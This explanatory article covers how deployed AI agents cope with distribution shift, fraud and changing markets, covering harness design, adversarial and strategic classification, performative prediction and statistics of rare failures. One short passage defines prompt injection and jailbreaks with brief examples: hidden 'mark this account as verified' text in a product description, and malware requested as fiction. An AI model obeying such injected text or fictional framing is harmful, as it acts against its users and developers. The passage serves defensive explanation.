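# How deployed AI agents cope with new attacks and changing markets without retraining

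## What does it mean for a deployed agent to cope with change without retraining?

An AI agent is a language model, or another model that has learned how to act, connected to software that lets it observe a situation, use tools and take several steps towards a goal. Companies use agents to screen payments, handle complaints, trade and watch for intrusions. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers inside it, and these normally stay fixed after deployment even as attackers and customers change. Researchers studying adaptation without retraining examine how well an agent handles such changes with its original training, and how much its operators can alter around the model without changing its weights.

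An online marketplace might use an agent to screen payments for fraud and decide refund claims for damaged goods, usually based on a photograph. The agent's model learned these tasks from several years of past orders and claims.

Then a new fraud method arrives, in which shoppers claim refunds with AI-generated pictures of damage. Many shops refund cheap goods based on a photo, because shipping the item back and inspecting it would cost more than it is worth. As Practical Ecommerce's *Fraud Prevention* points out, this assumes that the photo shows the actual product, and image generators have broken that assumption. Scott Tannen, who runs the bedding brand Boll & Branch, described one case in Modern Retail's *From Boll & Branch to Bogg, brands are battling a surge*. A shopper sent pictures of torn sheets, but the rip did not look like fraying cotton and one image still carried an AI watermark.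 The shopper stopped replying when staff asked for a video call. A British maker of ceramic mugs received a similar claim, according to Infobae's *Pequeños comercios de Reino Unido denuncian reembolsos fraudulentos* (2026), and noticed that the shards in the picture would not make a whole mug. People who knew the product caught these fakes. An agent trained only on real damage and older kinds of lies has had no occasion to learn such checks.

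The other change involves no attacker. In early 2020, pandemic-related products took less than a week to fill the ten most common Amazon searches in several countries, according to Benton Institute's *Our weird behavior during the pandemic is messing with AI models*. *New Behaviors Derail Old Training* reports that Featurespace, which supplies fraud detection to banks and insurers, had to revise its models of customer behaviour. Surges in demand for power tools and gardening supplies had previously set off alerts, but they had become normal. Lockdown orders like these lead the marketplace's agent to turn away good customers, a different error from paying thieves because of fake photographs.

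### The parts of an agent

*Beyond Handcrafted Security* (Ruan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a deployed agent as a pair, (M, H), where M is a language model with fixed weights and H is the harness, the software around it. Before each step, the harness builds the context, which is everything the model receives as input. Here that is the claim, the photograph, the buyer's history and the text of the refund policy. The harness then turns the model's output into an action, and it can check the action, block it or ask a person to confirm it. The result goes into the agent's history and the loop starts again. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) also includes retries, spending limits and stopping conditions in the harness.

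Two further parts, memory and tools, last beyond a single claim. Memory holds what the agent keeps from one case to the next, such as a note that a buyer has reported three broken mugs. Tools are the programs the agent can call, such as a payment lookup. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) counts memory and reusable skills as parts of the harness, while Ruan and colleagues treat them as separate stores that the harness reads. Keeping the parts separate is useful here because they change at different speeds and different people can write to them.

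| Part | In the refund agent | What changes it after deployment | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Learned patterns of honest and false claims | Training on new data | Slowest: someone must collect examples, train and test again |
| Context | Claim, photograph, history, policy text | The harness rebuilds it | At every step |
| Memory | Notes on earlier buyers and frauds | The agent or its operators write an entry | From one claim to the next |
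| Tools | Payment lookup, image check, refund function | Engineers add, replace or remove one | As fast as they can build and test it |
| Harness | Refund limits, order of checks, need for approval | Engineers, or another model, edit rules and code | Quickly for a limit, more slowly for new logic |

The same rule can go in more than one of these places, but some enforce it more strictly than others. If "Ask for a second photograph before refunding more than £50" is in the context, the model will follow it most of the time. If the rule is code in the harness, the harness blocks the refund until a second photograph arrives, whatever the model outputs.

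Ruan and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot touch the agent's weights or harness but can still get in through the user's request, outside content that the agent reads, its memory and its installed skills. These are largely the parts that change fastest, so an operator who relies on them to adapt quickly, for instance by storing security rules in memory, also has to protect them.

### Three meanings of "without retraining"

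The phrase covers three arrangements, and good results for one of them say little about the others.

A fixed agent may get a new case right through generalisation, because its training already covers what the case requires. For example, a model that has learned from thousands of pictures how cotton frays might doubt the picture of the torn sheets, even if it was never trained on a generated image. Generalisation works on the first fake, before anyone has noticed the new fraud. But a fixed agent that misses the first fake will probably keep missing others like it.

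Adaptation also leaves the weights fixed, but it changes the agent's behaviour through its context, memory, rules or harness. After a few confirmed fakes, the operators could add a description of them to the policy text, or store the fakes as examples for the agent to look up. In Infobae's account, Hannah Marriott of Cardiff Business School suggests the blunter measure of requiring the physical return of the item before any refund. This harness rule works even if the model never learns to recognise a fake. Ruan and colleagues automate this kind of repair by having a language model read the records of failed runs and edit the part of the harness responsible.

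The literature often calls such systems self-evolving, but that term may also describe an agent that retrains. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) distinguishes static from evolving agents by which of their internal states they can modify from their own experience, and it counts the model among those states. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) also includes the model as one of the four main directions of evolution, along with memory, tools and workflow.

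The remaining arrangement keeps the main model fixed and adds a small detector that engineers or an automatic process keep training. *OpenEvoShield* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for groups of language-model agents that message one another. Small classifiers examine the pattern of messages, and the system updates their weights in each round of deployment. A penalty discourages changes to the weights that mattered most for recognising earlier attacks, so that training on a new attack does not erase the ability to recognise old ones. The marketplace could do something similar with a small image classifier.

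This is a borderline case. If retraining means changing the weights of the agent's main model, then nobody has retrained the agent, but another part of the system still learns by training. In OpenEvoShield, each classifier's reward depends on comparing its prediction with the true answer, so somebody has to supply true answers round after round. A marketplace can run such a detector even if it rents its main model from another company, but it will struggle to do so if it finds out about false claims months later or never.

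In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo (2026) draws a related distinction for agents that learn by trial and error. They may generalise to unseen conditions, adapt while conditions change, or do both. This matters when reading test results, because a frozen agent's score on unseen attacks measures generalisation, while a score after fifty rounds of feedback measures adaptation and depends heavily on how good the feedback was.

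### Kinds of distribution shift

Let x stand for what the agent receives, such as an order or a claim with its photograph, and y for the right answer, honest or fraudulent. P(x) describes how often each input turns up. P(y|x) is the probability of each answer once the input is known. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) uses the identity

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y|x)

to locate the source of a change. A distribution shift is any difference between this joint distribution in training or testing and the one the agent meets in use. Terminology varies a good deal, and several later papers follow the division that Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, proposed.

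In a change of inputs, or covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays the same. Help Net Security's *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (2026) reports that during one week in October 2026 an online marketplace received 414,210 visits from traffic bearing the name of a popular consumer AI agent. Every visit went to the sign-in page and returned an error, because attackers were testing stolen passwords in bulk. The traffic used a new name, but this pattern of behaviour already indicated abuse and still did. Markets can also change the inputs, as when shoppers buy through a chatbot and their honest orders arrive in an unfamiliar form. The Paypers' *Riskified report key takeaways* describes a test of OpenAI's checkout inside ChatGPT by Riskified, a fraud-prevention company with an interest in the finding. The transactions lacked 34% of the data that fraud models typically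 use, and orders went through that a competent system should have declined.

A change in how common each class is, or prior probability shift, alters P(y) while the members of each class look as they did before. A gang that files ten times as many false claims, all of the familiar sort, produces one. So does a one-off sale that brings in a crowd of honest buyers: the fraudulent share of orders falls although the thieves have done nothing different. (A sale that comes every year is another matter. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) reserves "drift" for unforeseeable change and treats expected seasonal movement as part of the pattern to be learned.)

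*Shift Happens* (2021) explains that Bayes' theorem can correct the model's probabilities for this kind of change if the new class frequencies are known. Suppose 2% of claims in the training data were fraudulent, and the model gives a particular claim a 20% probability of fraud. If fraudulent claims rise to 10% of the total, the odds that this claim is fraudulent are multiplied by (0.10/0.90) ÷ (0.02/0.98), or about 5.4, which raises the probability to about 58%. A line of code in the harness can make this correction without changing the weights.

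Strictly speaking, P(y|x) also changed in that example, since the same claim now deserves more suspicion, but it changed by a known factor. In concept drift, the link between the evidence and the answer changes in a way nobody has specified. A photograph of torn sheets that was once enough for a refund may now warrant further questions. Honest commerce also provides examples, such as the bulk order of power tools and automated shopping. Semafor's *The tech behind agentic commerce* notes that security companies used to treat the detection of a software agent on a website as sufficient evidence of malice. Now the agent may be buying on a customer's behalf. In *Agentic commerce is here*, Fergerson (2026) describes a test purchase through the AI search service Perplexity that the retailer later reported as apparent fraud because it seemed to come from a bot. In lending, *Managing dataset shift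 by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives a sudden change in the economy or in loan policy as the common example. After such a change, an applicant with the same income and history can become a worse risk.

Some papers, including *Learning under Concept Drift*, use "concept drift" for any change in P(x, y). The narrower sense, a change in the right answers for the same inputs, is more useful to an operator because the remedies differ. Old examples may remain valid and helpful when only the inputs have changed, as *A Systematic Study of Online Class Imbalance Learning with Concept Drift* (2017) observes. If the right answers have changed, old examples can mislead, and the usual methods need feedback on whether recent decisions were correct. Watching the inputs may not reveal this kind of change. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data*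 (2020) describes a form of concept shift in which the data, without labels, look the same before and after.

The kind of shift an agent faces also depends on what it can observe. The password attack above is concept drift for a filter that reads only a visitor's declared name, because a name that used to indicate a harmless shopper now indicates a thief. The same attack is only a change of inputs for a filter that follows the whole session. Better evidence can sometimes turn concept drift into a change of inputs, which is easier to handle. Boll & Branch's staff did roughly this by asking for a video call.

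Several of these changes happen at once in a real marketplace. Zhang and colleagues assume that attacks and normal behaviour both keep shifting. Their system learns quickly about attacks but slowly about normal behaviour, because a detector that updates its model of normal behaviour too quickly may learn to treat an attack as normal.

### Edge cases, novel cases and attacks on the model

An edge case can occur under known conditions but is rare or extreme, so training and test data contain few examples of it. One example is a buyer whose parcels really do arrive broken three times in a month. Most test sets contain so few edge cases that an agent can fail nearly all of them and still have a high average score. A novel case is of a kind that was absent from the training data. Joelle Pineau, then a head of AI research at Facebook, told Fortune (2020) that when the pandemic began, the company's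 translation systems encountered terms that were new to them. *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (2021) puts samples from unknown classes in a separate category, and OpenEvoShield labels attacks UNKNOWN when they fit none of the types it has learned.

More data from the same source will eventually contain more edge cases, but claims filed before image generators existed can't include a generated photograph. Novelty is relative to a training set. A kind of fake that is missing from a classifier's training set of old claims may be described in a language model's training text, if that text included news stories about refund fraud. Novelty is also temporary. The food-delivery company Zomato noticed the new method through a sudden spike in complaints about smashed cakes, according to Financial Express' *When customers are deceivers*, and by then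 the fakes were already common.

Two kinds of attack exploit a language model's tendency to follow instructions. Prompt injection hides instructions in material an agent reads, to make the agent act against its user's wishes. A seller might hide the words "mark this account as verified" in a product description that the marketplace's agent will process. A jailbreak is input from the user, designed to make a model do something its developer trained it to refuse. Someone might ask for working malware as part of a scene in a novel, hoping the model will treat the request as fiction.

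## Why do attackers and markets keep producing situations the agent has not seen?

Fraudsters have a reason to look for the cases an agent gets wrong, and once they find one they can repeat it. Markets change for more varied reasons, including people adjusting to the agents they deal with. Deploying the agent causes some of these changes, so data from before deployment would not contain them.

### Attackers respond to the rule they face

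Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modelled spam filtering as a game between a spammer and a classifier, a program that sorts messages into spam and legitimate mail. The moves come in this order:

1. The defender trains a filter on past email, assuming that nobody has altered the messages to fool it.
2. The spammer, who knows the filter, finds the cheapest change that would get each blocked message through. If the change costs less than a delivered message is worth, the spammer makes it.
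3. The defender works out which changes a spammer would make and builds a new filter that allows for them.

Their filter adds up evidence from each feature of a message, such as whether a particular word appears in it:

score(x) = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(xᵢ | spam) / P(xᵢ | legitimate)]

Some spam filters add up a score for each word in a message and block the message if the total is above a threshold. Words that are more common in legitimate mail than in spam have negative scores, so a spammer can keep the sales pitch and add ordinary words until the total falls below the threshold.

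Dalvi and colleagues tested spam filters on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages. When a simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, the ordinary filter missed all 481. A filter designed to anticipate the additions missed only 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. The new filter helped less when the spammer replaced words with synonyms, missing 164 messages compared with the ordinary filter's 408.

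These results assume that each side knows the other's costs and that the spammer knows the filter exactly. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, call the attacker's perfect knowledge unrealistic and study how an attacker can learn enough about a filter to get past it. A refund fraudster could do this by filing a few small claims and seeing which ones the shop pays. For a real shop, the assumption about the defender's knowledge is more doubtful, because the improved filter only had to handle changes that its designers had listed in advance, and a shop is unlikely to list a kind of fake that nobody has tried yet.

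When Dalvi and colleagues let the game between spammers and filters continue, it never reached a stable state. Spammers added words typical of legitimate mail, which made those words common in spam, so the next filter stopped treating them as signs of legitimate mail. The spammers then dropped the words, the following filter counted them as legitimate again, and the filter's performance alternated between two levels. According to the paper, ordinary methods for concept drift do not solve this problem because they account for data that changes over time, but not for data that changes in response to the classifier.

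Honest people adjust to rules too. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, start from the finding that children from homes with more books do better at school. If a school used this to choose its pupils, parents could fill an attic with books nobody reads. In their game:

1. A player called Jury publishes a classifier f, which outputs +1 (accept) or −1 (reject).
2. A player called Contestant sees f and may change the input from x to x′, at a cost c(x, x′).
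3. Jury applies f to x′, and succeeds if the output is the right answer for the original x.

Contestant picks the x′ that maximises f(x′) − c(x, x′), where f is either −1 or +1 and c(x, x′) is the cost of changing the input from x to x′. Raising f from −1 to +1 gains 2, so Contestant changes the input only if the change costs less than 2.

Suppose the school wants families who started with more than 100 books, and each extra book costs 0.04. A family will then buy at most 49 books. If the school sets the bar at 150, a family with 101 books can reach it by buying 49 more, and a family with 100 cannot. The school therefore accepts exactly the families it wanted, but some deserving families have to buy books to get in.

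This works because the school knows what books cost. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for a broad class of such cost functions, but show that for costs in general, even approximating the best classifier is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that finding even a locally best rule is hard, under a similar assumption. Keeping the rule secret helps for a while, but Hardt and colleagues point out that outsiders can often infer it from its decisions. A stronger defence is to rely on evidence that outsiders would lose too much by faking. For example, a spammer who removes the malicious link from a message defeats the purpose of sending it.

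### How fraud is changing in the UK

UK losses to payment fraud rose 4% to £1.28 billion in 2025, and confirmed cases rose 11% to 4.06 million, according to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026*, which collects figures from the country's banks and payment firms.

Card fraud has moved towards many small thefts. The average loss per case fell from £410 in 2015 to £158 in 2025, while cases reached a record 3.78 million. Banks introduced one-time passcodes to confirm purchases, which UK Finance credits with reducing the loss per case, but criminals now talk customers into revealing the codes. A fraud agent that had learned to look for a single large purchase would be poorly prepared for this pattern.

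The other big change is in fraud losses on payments that customers approve themselves. In 2020, more than half of these losses came from scams that divert a payment from its intended recipient, for instance by sending a house buyer false account details for their solicitor. By 2025, that share had fallen to under a quarter. Losses to dishonest recipients, such as sellers of fake investments, rose 35% in a year to £437 million. Banks can catch some diverted payments by checking the account holder's name, but this check does not help when the victim intends to pay the person running the scam.

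The figures are consistent with criminals moving to where the defence fails, but they do not show whether the same gangs switched methods. They also include each fraud only once it is confirmed, which can take years for investment and romance scams, so part of the 2025 rise comes from frauds that began earlier. UK Finance, which represents the banks, uses the report to argue that technology companies should bear more of the cost, but this affects its recommendations more than its counts.

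Open Banking (2026) describes a less dramatic change in fraud involving payments made directly from bank accounts. Firms reported that this fraud was becoming more sophisticated but not fundamentally different, and that it was growing roughly in line with payments. They also said that new ways of paying, and merchants new to the system, created weak points. An old trick can therefore be unfamiliar to an agent when it comes through a new payment method or merchant.

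### When a model changes its own data

A model can change the data it later receives, even if nobody is trying to fool it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and so charges the borrower more interest. The higher payments make default more likely.

Let θ stand for the model's weights and D(θ) for the distribution of cases and outcomes that follows from deploying it. If ℓ(Z; θ) measures the model's error on a case Z, its performative risk is

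PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

When attackers and markets respond to an agent, changing its parameters θ changes both its predictions and the cases they will be tested on, whereas in ordinary training the data stay the same.

The usual response is to retrain on whatever data the last model produced:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θₜ)

A model is at a stable point if it is the best fit to the data that it helps to create, so retraining on that data does not change it.

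One of the paper's examples can be put in terms of loans. Suppose 70% of a risky group would default if the bank's predictions had no effect, and a model trained on that group predicts 70%. When the bank acts on this prediction, defaults rise to 72%. Retraining raises the prediction to 72%, which raises defaults to 72.2%, and after a few more rounds both settle at about 72.2%. The model with the lowest performative risk, however, predicts 75%, and 72.5% of the group then default. Its prediction is too high, but it causes more defaults, which makes the outcomes easier to predict. A model with low performative risk is therefore not necessarily good for the people whose outcomes it predicts.

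In this example the stable point and the optimum are close together, but they can be far apart. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) notes that stable models can have very high performative risk, and that retraining until the model stops changing leads only to stability. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a model's predictions can match the outcomes they cause even when its performative risk is the highest possible.

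Retraining may also never settle on a stable model. Suppose a refund model assigns one probability of fraud to all claims of a certain kind. If that probability is at least one half, the shop inspects the claims and fraudsters stay away, so the next batch of data contains only honest claims. The retrained model then puts the probability at 0, the shop stops inspecting, and every claim in the following batch is false. The next retraining moves the probability to 1, the one after that returns it to 0, and the cycle continues. The mathematics is the same as in a small example from Perdomo and colleagues' paper, and the pattern closely resembles the spam filter that kept changing how it treated ordinary words.

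Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining reaches a single stable point under three conditions:

- The error measure is smooth: its slope changes at a rate of at most β as the model or the data change.
- The error measure is strongly convex: it curves upwards everywhere, by at least an amount γ, so it has one clear minimum.
- The data respond only mildly to the model. If two models differ by some distance, the distributions they produce differ by at most ε times that distance, and ε is less than γ/β.

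Each round of retraining then leaves the distance to the stable point at most εβ/γ times its previous value, where εβ/γ is below 1. If any of these conditions fails, retraining does not always converge. The guarantee does not cover a language-model agent, because the training error of a large neural network is not convex in its weights.

The theory also assumes that deploying the same model twice produces the same data both times. Attackers break this assumption when they gain access to a new tool between deployments. A model that was stable against last year's fraudsters could face different claims this year even if nobody has changed it.

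### Why markets change without an attacker

A market regime is a period in which prices, volatility or demand follow a broadly stable pattern. Some regimes end because of outside events, as many did when the pandemic began, and others because people in the market change what they do.

Economists used to predict the effects of new policies from relationships they had estimated from past data. In an influential 1976 paper, *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique*, the economist Robert Lucas objected that those relationships depended on what people expected the government to do, so a new policy could change the relationship used to justify it. For example, if unemployment has tended to fall when inflation rose, a government might try to create jobs by raising inflation. Once workers and firms expect the higher inflation, they build it into wages and prices, and the extra jobs may not appear.

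A shop's pricing agent can run into the same problem. It might learn from past sales that a discount persuades people to return to an abandoned basket. If it offers the discount every time, regular customers will learn to abandon their baskets to get it, and the old sales data will no longer describe their behavior.

Under the efficient markets hypothesis, prices rationally reflect all available information at once, while behavioural economists emphasise the role of fear and greed. Lo (2004) tries to reconcile the two views in *The Adaptive Markets Hypothesis*, using ideas from evolution. As Lo explained to Jaye (2017), people act in their own interest, make mistakes, learn and adapt, and a process like natural selection then works on individuals, institutions and markets. On this account, a profitable strategy attracts imitators until it earns less, and its success depends on the mix of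 people using it. The hypothesis gives a good reason to expect old patterns to fade, but it does not predict when a particular one will.

In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) measured how much the returns from known stock market patterns fade. They took 97 company characteristics that published studies had linked to later stock returns. For each one, they formed a portfolio that bought the fifth of stocks expected to do best and bet against the fifth expected to do worst. Compared with the period covered by the original study's data, returns were 26% lower between the end of that data and publication, and 58% lower after publication.

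The first decline is an upper limit on how much of the original result was a statistical fluke, since some traders may have learned of the finding before publication. McLean and Pontiff attribute the remaining 32 percentage points to investors who traded on the published research. Returns fell further for signals in stocks that are cheap and easy to trade, as one would expect if traders caused the decline. Their 2013 draft, with 82 characteristics, put the declines at about 10% and 35%, so the exact numbers deserve some caution. Both versions find that signals weaken after publication but don't disappear.

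### Many agents with one model

If many firms build trading agents on the same language model, the agents may make the same mistakes at the same time. Suppose n agents each estimate what a share is worth, each estimate has an error with variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ. The variance of their average error is

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

If 100 agents make unrelated errors, most of the errors cancel out, and the variance of their average error is 1% of σ², the variance of a single agent's error. With a correlation of 0.9, it is about 90% of σ², and adding more agents barely helps. If the shared error is that bad news looks worse than it is, most of the agents sell together. The price drops, the drop enters each agent's context as further bad news, and they may sell again. A test on historical prices would miss this, because orders from the agent and its copies did not affect those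 prices.

There is some evidence of crowding among human investors. McLean and Pontiff found that after a signal was published, trading volume rose in the relevant stocks. The signal's returns also moved more closely with those of other published signals, and less closely with those of signals not yet published. This suggests that the same investors were using many published signals at once, so a loss on one could coincide with losses on the others.

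A shared model can also pull prices towards its own predictions. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) cites the sociologists MacKenzie and Millo, who studied the Black-Scholes-Merton formula for pricing options and concluded that it "made itself true" by shaping how traders behaved. A trader could have taken the formula's growing accuracy as proof that it described the market well, when it had grown more accurate partly because so many traders used it.

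The two findings show that shared information and shared methods can align trading, but neither concerns language models, and McLean and Pontiff's data end in 2013. How closely AI agents' trades align will depend on how much their instructions, data and limits differ, even when the agents have the same weights.

### How the two kinds of change differ

| | Attackers | Markets |
|---|---|---|
| Who causes the change | People who profit from the agent's errors | Many buyers and sellers, and outside events |
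| Whether it targets this agent | Often, or a defence that many firms share | Usually not, unless others exploit its predictable orders |
| How abrupt it is | Sudden once a working method spreads | Days in a crisis, years for a fading signal |
| How soon the agent learns of an error | Sometimes months or years later, but with a fairly clear answer | The result comes quickly, but its cause may stay unclear for years |

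When a fraud is confirmed, the operator learns that a particular decision was wrong, but confirmation takes time. Some mistakes are never reported. If an agent blocks an honest payment, the customer may shop elsewhere without complaining. A trading agent's profit or loss is known almost immediately, but it is not a reliable measure of whether the decision was good.

McLean and Pontiff's averages show roughly how long it can take to tell bad luck from a lasting change. Their portfolios earned 0.58% a month in the original samples and about 0.34 percentage points less after publication. Suppose the monthly returns of one such portfolio have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Its average shortfall would reach twice its standard error only after about 317 months, or 26 years. A sudden crash would be obvious much sooner, but an agent that relied on returns alone could keep trading a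 weakened signal for decades before detecting the change.

Price manipulation combines an attack with a market change. In spoofing, a trader places large buy orders they intend to cancel. An agent that treats those orders as a sign of demand may raise its own bid, and the trader sells to it before cancelling them. Like a spammer who changes the words in a message, the trader alters what the agent observes, at the risk that some of the false orders go through. A seller can similarly mislead a shop's pricing agent by placing fake orders for a product. A trading agent may notice its loss within minutes, but a price drop after spoofing can look much like one caused by real news. Records of who placed and cancelled the orders would help the agent tell the two apart, if it has access to them.

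## Why does high accuracy on familiar cases say little about edge cases?

Overall accuracy weights every case equally, so it mostly reflects performance on the most common cases. Suppose the marketplace's agent handles 10,000 payments and refund claims a day. Of these, 99% are ordinary, and the agent gets 99.5% of them right. The other 1% are unusual (edge cases, novel cases and attacks), and it gets only 60% of those right.

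If an agent makes about 50 errors on 9,900 ordinary cases and 40 on 100 unusual ones, its overall accuracy is 99.1%, even though the unusual cases account for nearly half of its errors. Paying an organised gang might cost a hundred times as much as annoying one customer. If mistakes on unusual cases are that much more costly, they account for about 99% of the loss.

An agent's accuracy on unusual cases can't be calculated from its overall accuracy of 99.1% alone. If the agent handles 10,000 cases a day, 100 of them unusual, it makes about 90 errors a day. It could get anywhere from 10 to all 100 of the unusual cases right, depending on how many of those errors fall on them.

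### Average accuracy, expected loss and the worst case

Let q be the share of cases that are unusual, a the agent's accuracy on ordinary cases and b its accuracy on unusual ones. Overall accuracy is a weighted average:

accuracy = (1 − q) × a + q × b

With q at 1%, a ten-point change in b moves the total by a tenth of a point. To include money, let c be the cost of an error on an ordinary case and C the cost of an error on an unusual one. The expected loss per case is

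loss = (1 − q) × (1 − a) × c + q × (1 − b) × C

An engineer trying to raise accuracy may choose different improvements from one trying to reduce loss. If C is 100 times c, raising accuracy on ordinary cases from 99.5% to 99.9% would prevent about 40 errors a day and bring overall accuracy to 99.5%, but it would reduce the loss by only 1%. Raising accuracy on unusual cases from 60% to 70% would prevent only ten errors a day and bring overall accuracy to 99.2%, but it would reduce the loss by a quarter.

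Attackers can also change q, the share of unusual cases. If fraudsters raise it to 10%, the same agent makes 445 errors a day and its accuracy drops to 95.6%. This assumes that they send a random mix of unusual cases, of which the agent gets 60% right. Fraudsters who track which of their false claims the shop pays could instead send 900 copies of those, and the agent would get all 900 wrong.

| | 1% unusual | 10% unusual, random mix | 10% unusual, attackers repeat what works |
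|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on ordinary cases | 49.5 | 45 | 45 |
| Errors on unusual cases | 40 | 400 | 940 |
| Overall accuracy | 99.1% | 95.6% | 90.2% |
| Daily loss (one ordinary error = 1) | about 4,050 | about 40,000 | about 94,000 |

For an attacker who can choose any input, the relevant quantity is the worst case:

worst case = the largest loss(x) for any x in S

Here S is the set of inputs the attacker can send, and loss(x) is what the agent's decision on x costs the shop. The formula does not include how often each input normally occurs, so accuracy alone does not determine the worst case. Suppose an agent mishandles only one kind of claim, which honest buyers send once in a million cases. Its accuracy on honest buyers' claims is 99.9999%, but an attacker who discovers that kind of claim can send it every time.

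Operators can limit the worst case without making the model more accurate. A £50 refund limit in the harness caps the loss on each claim. Requiring buyers to return the goods removes many false claims from S, because a buyer who sends back an undamaged item gains little from lying.

### How many tests rare cases need

A random sample contains few unusual cases. If 1% of cases are unusual, a test of 1,000 would include about ten, and an agent that gets 60% of unusual cases right could score anywhere from 30% to 90% on those ten by luck.

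Now suppose the agent makes no mistakes on n unusual cases. If its true failure rate is p and the cases are independent, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, which deals with small medical trials, sets this probability equal to the chance of error that the researcher will accept. For 95% confidence, that gives

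(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 cases without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark of agent reliability, uses this rule to plan its tests. The benchmark needs a few hundred runs without damage under each condition to support a claim that an agent does damage in fewer than 1% of runs.

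The rule also works for subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out for drug side effects in particular age groups. Then n counts only the members of the subgroup, so thousands of successes on ordinary refund claims provide no evidence about unusual ones. If 1% of cases are unusual, about 30,000 randomly drawn cases are needed to get 300 unusual ones on average, and about 33,000 to be 95% sure of getting that many. The marketplace receives 30,000 cases in three days, but someone has to establish the right answer for each. For a kind of fraud that makes up one case in 10,000, getting 300 examples would take about 3 million cases, or 300 days of traffic.

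Collecting unusual cases on purpose and testing the agent on those takes much less work. The operator can then put the measured b into the formulas above, with a current estimate of q.

Three hundred tests may also contain much less than 300 tests' worth of evidence. A tester might write 30 false claims and make ten versions of each by changing names and amounts. If the agent always treats the versions of a claim alike, there are really only 30 tests, and the upper bound is about 10%. In general, with m versions of each claim and a correlation of ρ between their results, the effective number of tests is

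n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

With ρ at 0.5, the 300 tests give about as much information as 55 independent tests, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 5.5%. A run without any failures gives no way to estimate ρ. *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials* therefore calculated the bound for assumed correlations of 0, 0.5 and 1, because the children had received several treatments each and none of the treatments caused a recorded side effect.

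The same difficulty affects published tests of AI models. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined a few zero or near-zero results from AI developers. OpenAI's came from repeated attempts at a single task. In a report on Google's Gemini, a challenge counted as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. Neither count can simply be used as n, the number of independent trials. A reported 0% with no number of trials gives no upper bound on the true rate, and it may not mean zero failures, since the developer could have rounded it.

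Failures also lower measured accuracy only if someone notices them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects before accepting a report that a drug had none. Similarly, if a refund agent approves a false claim and nobody discovers it, the approval looks correct in the agent's records.

Even a well-run test bounds the error rate only for cases chosen the same way as the test cases. If 1% of possible false claims get past the agent, an attacker who makes 300 independent attempts has a 95% chance of finding one that works, and can then reuse it.

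### Does a better model solve the problem?

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found considerable evidence in *Accuracy on the Line* that models with higher accuracy on standard tests also tend to do better on unusual cases. They tested more than 3,000 models, mostly image classifiers, on new cases from the same source as their training data and on cases from elsewhere, such as satellite images from later years or wildlife photographs from cameras in new places.

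They then plotted each model's two accuracies against each other on a probit scale (the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative probability), which stretches the ends so that going from 99% to 99.9% counts as a large step. In many of the comparisons, the models lay close to a straight line. For the satellite images, the line accounted for 98% of the variation in accuracy on the unfamiliar set.

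Models on such a line usually still do worse on unfamiliar cases, and better training closes the gap slowly. If the line passes through the origin with a slope of 0.7, a value Miller and colleagues use in a simulation, a model with 99% accuracy on familiar cases would get about 94.8% of unfamiliar cases right. Raising its accuracy on familiar cases to 99.9% would raise its accuracy on unfamiliar ones to about 98.5%. That improvement cuts errors on familiar cases by a factor of ten, but errors on unfamiliar cases by a factor of only about 3.4.

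With some changes in the data, accuracy on familiar cases and accuracy on new ones did not fall along a line. On breast tissue images, models that were 95% accurate on slides from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on slides from a new hospital. Accuracy under attacks designed to fool a model does not follow the line either.

A simple mathematical model from Miller and colleagues helps explain the difference. Each case is a point in d-dimensional space, and each classifier measures evidence along one direction in that space. Suppose a change in the world moves all the cases in the same random direction. When d is large, that direction is almost at right angles to the one a classifier uses, so the change does little to favour one classifier over another. Departures from the line shrink in proportion to 1/√d. But the proof requires the change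 to be independent of the classifiers, and an attacker who knows a classifier can move cases along exactly the direction it uses. The spammers who added ordinary words to their messages did something similar.

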